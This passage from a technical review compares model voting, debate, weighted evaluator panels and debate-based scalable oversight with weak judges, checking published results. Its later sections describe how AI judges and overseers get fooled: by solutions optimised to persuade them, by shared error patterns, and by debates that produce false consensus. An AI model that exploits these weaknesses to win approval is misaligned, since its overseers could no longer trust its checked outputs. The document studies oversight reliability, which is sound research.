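Manrique and colleagues identified Gemini as the best model from the same 305 multiple-choice questions, but choosing it after seeing the scores explains little of its lead. It was significantly more accurate than each of the other 14 models. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 also scored slightly higher than the vote, at 86.9%, 85.9% and 85.6%, so a user could have done at least as well as the panel without picking the best model. For example, a user who chose GPT-5.4 because it scored highest on the benchmark's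 737 written-answer questions would have beaten the vote by 1.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, or about five questions.

The panel was weak partly because it counted every model's vote equally. Its members scored between 57.7% and 90.5%, with an average of 74.6%. The vote beat that average by almost ten points but still fell well short of the best member. In the product panel, the best judge was only about four points above the average, so the vote had a much smaller gap to close. A vote among only the top few models might have done better, but Manrique and colleagues did not report one.

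They blame correlated errors, because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Random guessing among three wrong options would produce much less agreement on most questions. But the 87% is too high if it includes questions that only one model missed, because those count as 100% agreement.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but random guessing would produce almost the same figure. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of the time. The result therefore can't support Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models collectively know the answer. An oracle that picks the right answer whenever any model gives it would score almost perfectly even if the models knew nothing, so the gap between the vote and the oracle is a poor measure of how much a real selector could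 recover.

Several of the hardest questions referred to a legal document that the prompt did not include, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself. As on MMLU-Pro, unfair questions like these make models seem more likely to share mistakes than they are.

### Debates between different models

Debate benefits from using different models only if they can correct one another's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues, who had found that single-model debate performed poorly, reported that mixing models improved every debate method they tried. For each agent response, their software chose at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows average accuracy over nine benchmarks.

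| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only (%) | Llama only (%) | Mixed (%) | Mixed compared with the better model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' format | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 | +2.4 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 | +2.3 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 | +0.3 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 | −1.7 |

Zhang and colleagues report gains of 2.7% to 8.2% from mixing two models, measured against the average of the two single-model teams. Against the better of those teams, the gain is at most 2.4 points, and AgentVerse did worse with both models than with only GPT-4o-mini. A single chain of thought from GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks, higher than all four mixed teams.

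The mixed teams improved when Zhang and colleagues told the agents to reason step by step. With this instruction, the mixed team in Du and colleagues' format averaged 79.3%, compared with 78.2% for the GPT-4o-mini team. The mixed team's advantage came entirely from the five general-knowledge benchmarks, and it was no better on mathematics and programming. That pattern makes sense if the models know different facts but make similar mistakes in calculation.

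On the seven benchmarks where a vote is possible, this mixed team averaged 82.1%, compared with 80.4% for self-consistency with GPT-4o-mini. This is the best result for debate in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But the debate included Llama, the better of the two models on MMLU, while the vote used only GPT-4o-mini, so the lead may not come from discussion.

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting in 80 mixed teams, using the same models for both. They sorted 19 small models into strong, middling and weak groups and built teams of three from every combination of groups, such as two strong models and a weak one. No team had two models from the same generation of one developer's line. Each team debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine independent answers, three from each member.

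Across arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%. The 95% interval for the votes' lead is 0.5 to 1.6 points, and a repeat with different questions gave almost the same result. Debate won 83 of the 320 comparisons, and the two methods tied on MMLU.

Across the experiments, debating agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one almost twice as often as they switched from right to wrong. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities they started with, while teams of copies of one model overturned 42.9%, so using different models did help agents notice errors. But collecting more independent answers overturned wrong majorities among three answers at least as well.

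The quality of the members mattered most. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7% after debating and teams of three weak ones scored 75.6%, with the other combinations in between. Only the all-strong teams did significantly better with debate than with a vote, by 0.4 points. Teams of five agents drawn from four models roughly tied with a 15-answer vote. Their one clear win, of 2.8 points on MMLU, came when two of the five agents used the weakest model. One isolated win among 20 combinations of team type and task is weak evidence.

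Some weaker teams of mixed models did gain a great deal. In 19 cases, a debating team beat the single answer of its best member by at least ten points. Ferreira and colleagues chose these cases because debate had done well in them, yet voting gained even more, an average of 16.4 points compared with 13.5 for debate. Part of both gains comes from having nine answers instead of one, so the cases do not show how much came from using different models.

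### Copies with different characters

Using several models is inconvenient, and many debate systems instead give copies of one model different characters or specialties. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether this makes their thinking more diverse. They wrote 50 unconventional personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and measured how similar each model's internal representations of them were. A team's diversity score was the determinant of its table of similarities. For three personas that all have the same similarity *s* to one another, this is

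*D* = 1 − 3*s*² + 2*s*³,

which is 0.90 when *s* is 0.2 and only 0.03 when *s* is 0.9. For each of 23 models, they found the most and least diverse trios among all the possible ones, along with nine steps in between. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with an ordinary debate without personas.

| Task | Most similar personas (points) | Most diverse personas (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −4.3 | −2.7 |
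| MMLU | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −7.3 | −4.4 |

Both similar and diverse personas lowered accuracy, and similar ones lowered it more. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that playing a role uses up capacity that a small model needs to answer the question. In one of the extreme cases, Ministral 3 8B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 72% to 39% with the most diverse personas. That drop accounts for about a third of the average loss on that task.

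Personas changed how the agents wrote and how often they were right, but more diverse personas did not make the agents disagree more in their first answers. More varied temperatures within a team made no measurable difference to the accuracy of its vote.

Personas may work better with larger models. The loss shrank as models became more capable, and the largest model tested, Llama 4 Scout, scored 87% on MMLU with its most diverse personas, compared with 83% for a vote without them. That four-point lead comes from one model on 100 questions, so it could easily be chance.

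## How much does a better or more independent evaluator buy?

A better evaluator can raise accuracy much more than discussion does, because a set of sampled answers often contains a right one that a majority vote misses. In one experiment, a carefully weighted panel of evaluators chose a right answer 15.5 percentage points more often than a majority vote did over the same number of answers. The gain depends on how well the evaluator rejects the solver's particular mistakes, and for some kinds of work there may be no available model that does this well.

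### Accepting and rejecting answers

Once a set of answers contains a correct one, the remaining problem is to recognize it. Another agent helps with this only if it brings new evidence, such as the output of a program it has run, or if it misjudges different items than the other agents do.

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and an evaluator accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, the evaluator accepts 540 right ones and 120 wrong ones, so 81.8% of the accepted answers are right. In general, this share is

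*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*),

where *p* is the solver's accuracy, *a* the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The table compares some ways to improve on 81.8%. Where there are two evaluators, both must accept an answer.

| Evaluation | Right answers accepted (of 600) | Wrong answers accepted (of 400) | Accepted answers that are right (%) |
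|---|---|---|---|
| Original evaluator | 540 | 120 | 81.8 |
| Better evaluator, accepting 10% of wrong answers | 540 | 40 | 93.1 |
| Two original evaluators, independent errors | 486 | 36 | 93.1 |
| Two original evaluators, error correlation of 0.4 | 508 | 70 | 87.9 |
| Two original evaluators, identical errors | 540 | 120 | 81.8 |

The better evaluator and the independent pair reach the same figure because both multiply the odds that an answer is right by 9. Those odds start at 1.5 to 1 for the solver's answers, and an acceptance multiplies them by *a*/*b*. That ratio is 9 for the better evaluator and 3 for the original one, so two independent acceptances multiply the odds by 3 twice, for a total of 9. The pair is less useful, though, because it accepts 54 fewer right answers than the better evaluator does.

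A second evaluator with the same errors as the first changes nothing, because it accepts exactly what the first one accepts. Real pairs of evaluators fall between having identical errors and having independent ones. When their errors have a correlation of 0.4, about what Kohli measured between judge models, the second evaluator provides just over half the gain of an independent one.

### Trying again until an answer passes

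If the evaluator rejects an answer, the solver can keep trying until an answer passes. In the example above, this takes 1.5 attempts on average. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), first published as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, examines how much retrying can improve accuracy when the evaluator is imperfect. For programs, the evaluator is often a set of unit tests, which check the code's output on only a few inputs, so some incorrect programs pass.

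Allowing more attempts makes the evaluator more likely to accept an answer, but it doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. If every question were equally hard for the solver in the example, the first accepted answer would be right 81.8% of the time, however many attempts the solver was allowed. A perfect evaluator doesn't have this limit, because it never accepts a wrong answer.

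Real questions vary in difficulty, which lowers the accuracy that resampling can reach. Suppose the solver is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, so that it still averages 60%. If it keeps trying until the evaluator accepts an answer, it is right on 96.4% of the easy questions but only 56.3% of the hard ones, an average of 76.3%. With a single attempt, the evaluator would reject many answers to the hard questions, but resampling replaces those rejections with accepted answers that are often wrong. A user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one may therefore do better with few attempts.

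Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar limit in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the paper that introduced GSM8K. They trained a verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, generated 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. This way, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered once. But accuracy stopped rising at about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. Choosing the highest score favors right answers, but it also favors wrong answers that the verifier scores too highly, and a larger set is more likely to contain one.

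### Weighting many weak evaluators

Most available evaluators are much weaker than an oracle. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this lowers accuracy. They sampled 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the college subjects of MMLU, and tried several ways of choosing among the answers, including reward models, which are trained to score an answer's quality.

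| How the final answer was chosen | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4 |
| Majority vote | 72.2 |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 72.7 |
| Average score from the top ten reward models | 69.1 |
| Weaver, a weighted panel | 87.7 |
| Oracle | 91.9 |

The vote scored 19.7 points below the oracle, and the reward model that did best on another benchmark closed only half a point of that gap. Averaging ten reward models did worse than the vote. Adding evaluators is therefore not enough, partly because their quality varies so much. On some tasks, the best and worst evaluators in the collection differed by up to 37.5 points in how often they picked a right answer.

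Weaver, the researchers' own method, uses a pool of 33 reward models and judge models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. It turns each evaluator's score into an acceptance or a rejection, discards the least reliable evaluators, and estimates how good the others are from how often they agree. If two evaluators err independently, the share of answers that both accept is

*pa₁a₂* + (1 − *p*)*b₁b₂*,

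with the same symbols as before and a subscript for each evaluator. Two evaluators like the one in the earlier example would both accept 52.2% of the solver's answers. If one of them instead accepted 66% of answers at random, they would both accept only 43.6%, which is what chance alone would produce. With enough evaluators, these agreement rates reveal *a* and *b* for each one without an answer key. Weaver needs only an estimate of *p*, which it takes from labels for about 1% of the data.

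Weaver then combines the verdicts on each answer by multiplying the odds that the answer is correct by *a*/*b* for each acceptance and by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) for each rejection. An evaluator that accepts at random has no effect, because its *a* and *b* are equal. Weaver selects the answer with the highest odds.

Weaver's main assumption is that its evaluators err independently, and the evidence on panels of judges makes that doubtful. When their errors overlap, Weaver counts the same evidence more than once. Combining up to 15 evaluators still improved on the best single one by up to 8.5 points, but each added evaluator helped less than the one before. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains partly to biases that the evaluators share on hard questions.

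The headline result also overstates the benefit of the weighting. Weaver beat the average of ten reward models by 18.6 points, but when both methods used the same evaluators, its lead was between 2.4 and 10.1 points. Much of the larger gap must come from a better pool of evaluators. Some experiments also fitted Weaver separately to groups of questions, sorted by the share of sampled answers that were right. A user without the answer key couldn't do this, so any score that depends on it is too optimistic.

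The other problem is computation. Scoring 100 answers with 33 evaluators takes 3,300 scores per question, while a vote takes none. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that thinks longer before answering, scored 86.7% on the same four benchmarks with a single answer per question, almost as high as Weaver. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reduced the computation by training a small 400-million-parameter evaluator to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance on GPQA Diamond. Their figures for the computation saved range from 97% to 99.97%, perhaps because some include the computation used to generate the answers.

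A good evaluator can also make up for a smaller solver. With Llama 3.1 8B as the solver and evaluators of similar size, Weaver averaged 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for a vote and 68.4% for a single answer from the 70B model. In Wunderlich and colleagues' experiments, however, voting, debate and mixture-of-agents all left the 8B model well below a single answer from a 70B model. Those methods used only Llama models, while Weaver used judgments from many separately trained models.

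### Judges that resemble the solver

The acceptance calculation depends on how often the evaluator accepts this particular solver's wrong answers. If both models share a misconception, the evaluator will tend to approve the resulting mistakes.

Liang and colleagues' GPT-4 judge may have preferred debaters that ran on GPT-4 because they resembled it or because they debated better. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) separates these explanations by measuring how much each judge's mistakes overlap with those of the models it scores, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracy alone. One of the judges, Gemma 2 27B, scored about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. The paper also finds, as Kim and colleagues did, that mistakes become more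 alike as models become more capable.

This is a correlation across models, so shared habits of style could explain part of it. But even a moderate preference can remove much of an evaluator's benefit. Suppose the evaluator in the example accepts 30% of wrong answers from most solvers, but 60% of those from a solver that resembles it. The share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 81.8% to 69.2%. If it accepted every wrong answer from that solver and still rejected 10% of the correct ones, the share would be 57.4%, lower than with no evaluator.

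Collecting wrong answers from the solver that will be used and counting how many the evaluator accepts is a more useful test than the evaluator's score on a general benchmark, which can't reveal how often it accepts that solver's mistakes. Self-review often fails, as it did for GPT-3.5 in Huang and colleagues' experiments, because a model that checks its own work is as similar to the solver as an evaluator can be.

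### Debate among judges

In 2023, Chan, Chen and colleagues built ChatEval, in which model judges debate which of two chatbot responses is better, though later researchers also tested it as a way to solve problems. Compared with one judge answering once, debate raised GPT-3.5's agreement with human judges on 80 open-ended questions from 53.8% to 60.0%, and GPT-4's from 61.3% to 63.8%. These gains amount to five questions for GPT-3.5 and two for GPT-4.

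*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which also proposed the "correct seed" theory of debate, compared debate with a vote. Seven copies of a model judged each item independently, then read one another's judgments and revised their own for up to ten rounds. The table shows debate's lead, in percentage points, over a vote among the seven initial judgments. JudgeBench and LLMBar involve choosing the better of two responses, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, BIG-Bench tests reasoning, and the last two benchmarks in the table involve images or other media.

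| Benchmark | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench | +0.3 | −4.4 | −7.8 | +0.8 |
| JudgeBench | +2.1 | +0.2 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| LLMBar | +1.0 | +3.6 | +2.3 | +4.1 |
| TruthfulQA | +1.5 | −3.9 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| MLLM-Judge | +1.1 | −0.5 | not reported | +1.3 |
| JudgeAnything | 0.0 | −0.8 | not reported | +2.3 |

Debate scored higher in 15 of the 22 comparisons and lower in six, but its average lead was only 0.3 points. Only three of the differences are clearly larger than the published margins of error. Debate did worse with Qwen and Llama on BIG-Bench and better with Gemini on LLMBar, where the score rose from 77.8% to 81.8%.

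The results for Gemini are more encouraging because debate helped it on all six benchmarks, by 2.1 points on average. Gemini was also the most accurate model on most of them, which fits Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that better models are better at recognizing a good argument. But the vote used seven judgments per item and the debate could use ten times as many, so a larger vote or more thinking per judge might have produced the same gain. In *SLMJury*, debate among small models was less accurate than the best individual judge.

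To save computation, Hu, Tan and colleagues stop the debate when further rounds no longer change the results. After each round, they count how many of the seven judges are right on each item and fit a curve to the distribution of these counts. They compare it with the previous round's curve using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. The debate ends once this gap has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. Debates ended after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than after all ten.

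The rule as described counts correct judgments, so it requires the answer key. In practice, a user would have to use labeled examples to choose a number of rounds, then apply it to new items. Even the shorter debates produced 14 to 56 judgments per item, two to eight times as many as the vote.

On JudgeBench, the number of correct judges per panel varied widely at first, but after two rounds of debate most panels had either seven correct judges or none. Debate made the judges nearly unanimous without making them much more accurate. This removes a useful warning, because users can treat a split vote as a sign that an item deserves a second look.

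### When no good evaluator exists

The strongest practical objection to spending the budget on a better evaluator is that one may not be available. Mathematics and programming have answer keys, proof checkers and tests, but many decisions have none of these.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field evaluated them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

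The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Almost all the other models scored within the range expected from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tasks.

It would take many such evaluators to catch up by voting. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are fully independent, 13 are needed for the majority to be right 77% of the time. If their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, any number of them would provide less than the equivalent of three independent votes.

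Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, but no other model improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Baig and colleagues also found two weaknesses. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs written for the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 already scored 69%. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but both weaknesses look easier to fix than a general lack of judgment.

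The labels are also less certain than an answer key. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% for strongly confident judgments made after discussion and 77% for the final pairs with clear gaps in score. A model that disagrees with these labels may sometimes be right about which project would turn out better.

In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could talk before finalizing their scores while the models could not, and asked whether debate was what the models lacked. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a reasoning model should use extra computation better by thinking alone than by acting out a discussion, but accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had conferred. Baig and colleagues did not test debating models, so their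 results can't show whether debate would have helped.

Their results for people only weakly support the idea that discussion was the important step. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose from 59% before discussion to 68% afterward, but the 68% figure is based on only 65 comparisons. Across all judgments, agreement fell from 53% to 49%. Discussion may have helped researchers learn which of their judgments to be confident in, for example by showing them that they had misread a proposal, but it did not make their judgments more consistent overall.

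Models do much better at research when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model works on a fixed problem by designing experiments, which a separate coding agent runs, and drawing conclusions from the results. Sherburn measures how much computation the model's experiments need to reach the same score as an expert's. Across eight tasks, the best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). TasteVal and TASTE test different skills and mostly different models, so the contrast between their results has several possible causes. One is that a model in TasteVal gets new evidence from every experiment, while a model judging a proposal in TASTE has only the text.

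## Does debate help a judge who is weaker than the debaters?

Debate can help a weaker judge, most clearly when the debaters can read something the judge cannot. When they can all read the same material, debate has helped mainly when a critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism. In those cases, a single critique gave nearly all the benefit.

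### Judging answers beyond one's own ability

Sometimes the model whose work needs checking is already the best one available, or its users don't trust it to judge itself. For these cases, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to compete in a zero-sum debate. The agents state their answers and take turns making short arguments, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

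In one of their examples, two agents debate where someone should go on vacation, with one suggesting Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, rather than compare every destination.

A mathematical example shows how much debate could help a weak judge. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge has time to test only one number. Alice must also state how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks the half he disputes. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

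Irving and colleagues prove that debate lets a judge limited to quick calculations settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, if it checked a single agent's answer instead. The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions whether this result carries over to real supervision, and argues that a theory of oversight must center on learning.

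"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate with a judge program that tried to recognize a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two agents that could see the whole image competed to convince the judge by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents had information that the judge lacked, as the debaters did in the most successful later experiments.

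### Debaters who know more than the judge

Researchers measure what a second side adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one advocate argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. This baseline comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study of human judges by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues. In the usual version, the experimenter assigns the advocate a wrong answer half the time.

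Consultancy can be an easy baseline to beat. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described an AI judge in an earlier study that sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. If it did so as often for wrong answers as for right ones, it was right only half the time. Some later experiments use open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it thinks is right.

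Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran the best-known test with hidden information in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). GPT-4 Turbo debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and the judge had to answer comprehension questions about it. Both human and model judges did better with debate than with consultancy or with no help. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety via Debate*, human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, against a baseline of 60%.

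In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate again helped when the judge could not see the text. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered directly. So some of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments probably came from debaters quoting relevant passages, which would help a judge even if debate did not improve its reasoning.

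Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges in debates with no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The share of judges who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

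Those percentages imply that 92 people judged the debates, so the 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points and could still be due to chance. The result is better evidence that debate corrects false beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges. Weighted votes among several people did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges gave mixed results. When Carro and colleagues did not assign them a starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop was not statistically significant. Panels of models did not improve significantly.

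### A critic for code and logic puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines more closely when debate helps if no information is hidden from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and argues for its view. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. Irving and colleagues proposed a win-or-lose contest, but here the critic may agree with the proposer. The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

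The problems were 976 competitive programming tasks from CodeContests+ and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a solver works out a rule from example grids and must produce exactly the right output grid. The score is macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for recognizing right solutions and for recognizing wrong ones. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 37.8, because it catches no mistakes.

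| Task | Debaters and judge | Problems each solves alone (%) | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 and 12.5 | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 and 28.8 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 and 65.2 | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
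| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 and 59.0 | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2 and 52.0 | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

The last four columns show the judge's macro-F1. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points with the first three pairs and made no measurable difference with the other two. With those first three pairs, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more right ones.

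In an online discussion of the results, a reader objected that macro-F1 can favor a judge that balances its verdicts, even if it is guessing. The researchers replied with plain accuracy figures. On that measure, debate led consultancy by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 points for the three successful pairs. These leads are smaller than the macro-F1 leads but still statistically significant.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online account updated in June 2026 with tests on mathematics, counts debate as helping in five of eight pairs, because it also beat consultancy on mathematics with the larger Qwen pair and with gpt-oss. But the gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 with debate, 68.2 with consultancy and 75.0 when it saw only the solution, so debate merely avoided the harm done by consultancy's one-sided advocacy. Debate beat showing the judge only the solution by more than two points in just four of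 the eight pairs.

### How capable the judge has to be

*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a minimum level of ability that a judge needs to benefit from debate, but the share of problems a judge can solve isn't enough to identify that minimum. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight and still benefited. On code, the judge that solved 65% of the problems benefited, while those that solved 59% and 52% did not, but three models are too few to set a cutoff.

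Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, or better by less than a point. Those judges also checked less when a critic was involved. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution for itself in 82% with consultancy but only 31% with debate. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67% to 53%. The three successful judges checked the solution for themselves at least 88% of the time in both formats.

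Two of the transcripts show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected a request only if *s* was below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tested *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which is impossible because the smallest sum is 5, and rejected the program.

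*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, takes the other case from the gpt-oss pair. A program failed when its input was zero, and the critic correctly identified the problem. The judge then wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and accepted the program despite the critic's objection.

Both conditions held for three pairs and failed for two, so this experiment can't show which one matters more. It is also unclear how much checking the successful judges did. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the gap, but the researchers suspect that the judge largely adopted the critic's verdict.

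Debate also helps less when the judge is already good. Elasky and colleagues had the 122B model, instead of the 35B model, judge the larger Qwen pair's transcripts on code. They also tried a simpler prompt that no longer urged the judge to be skeptical. The table shows the macro-F1 scores.

| What the judge read | 35B judge | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge | 122B judge, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
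| Solution only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| Consultancy | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| One critique | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 |

Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with the simpler prompt. When the judge was also stronger, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. The scores with a critique hardly changed, so debate's lead shrank because the unaided judge improved.

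These figures also support the case for a better evaluator. Having the stronger model judge the solution raised the score by 14 points, and giving the weaker judge a critique from that model raised it by 18.5. Most of the critique's benefit therefore came from the stronger model's own judgment. A user who trusts the stronger model could ask it for a verdict, and a vote among several of its verdicts might make up the remaining 4.5 points. Elasky and colleagues did not test such a vote, but they did give the judge two independent consultants instead of one. This brought no significant gain with the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller judge worse.

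### Rebuttals and better speeches

In the one-critique format, the judge reads the solution and the critic's opening but no later speeches. For the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time, so the later speeches rarely changed the verdict.

Two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, reported earlier experiments in February 2026, using GPT-5-mini debaters with a GPT-5-nano judge, and Qwen3-8B debaters with a Qwen3-4B judge. Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. In some formats, two debaters each defended their own program. When both GPT-5-mini programs failed their tests, the judge was right 62% of the time with consultancy and 11% with debate, perhaps because the debate format biased it toward judging one side correct.

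Elasky and colleagues later blamed this result on faulty tests. A broken test can fail a correct program, which makes a judge that accepted the program look wrong. They found quality problems in 57% of the tasks in the original benchmark. But the same tests were also used to score consultancy, and debate sometimes did worse on logic puzzles too, so faulty tests can't be the whole explanation.

The one result in debate's favor came when Elasky and Nakasako had the debaters write four versions of each speech and keep the highest-scoring one. On logic puzzles with the GPT-5 models and a single proposer, this selection raised the judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% with debate and lowered it from 78.0% to 75.0% with consultancy. Debate therefore gained 10.5 points relative to consultancy, and 8.8 points with the Qwen models. On programming tasks, selection favored consultancy by about two points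 with both sets of models. The other four comparisons showed no significant difference. Better speeches may help debate on hard problems, but the evidence for this comes from one kind of puzzle.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a related experiment that measures the accuracy of the chosen solution rather than of the judge's verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each of 28 problems, and a weaker model judged them, keeping the one it scored highest. On programming problems, choosing from more solutions lowered accuracy, because the selection favored solutions that fooled the judge. With a critique added, choosing from more solutions raised accuracy. Selecting the most effective critiques brought almost no further gain.

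Arcadia Alignment also found that rebuttals helped on programming and logic puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. Debate also did better on the first two tasks than letting the solver think for longer, using about as many tokens as the longest debate, but it did worse on proofs. This is one of the few comparisons between debate with a weak judge and longer thinking, though it covers only 28 problems.

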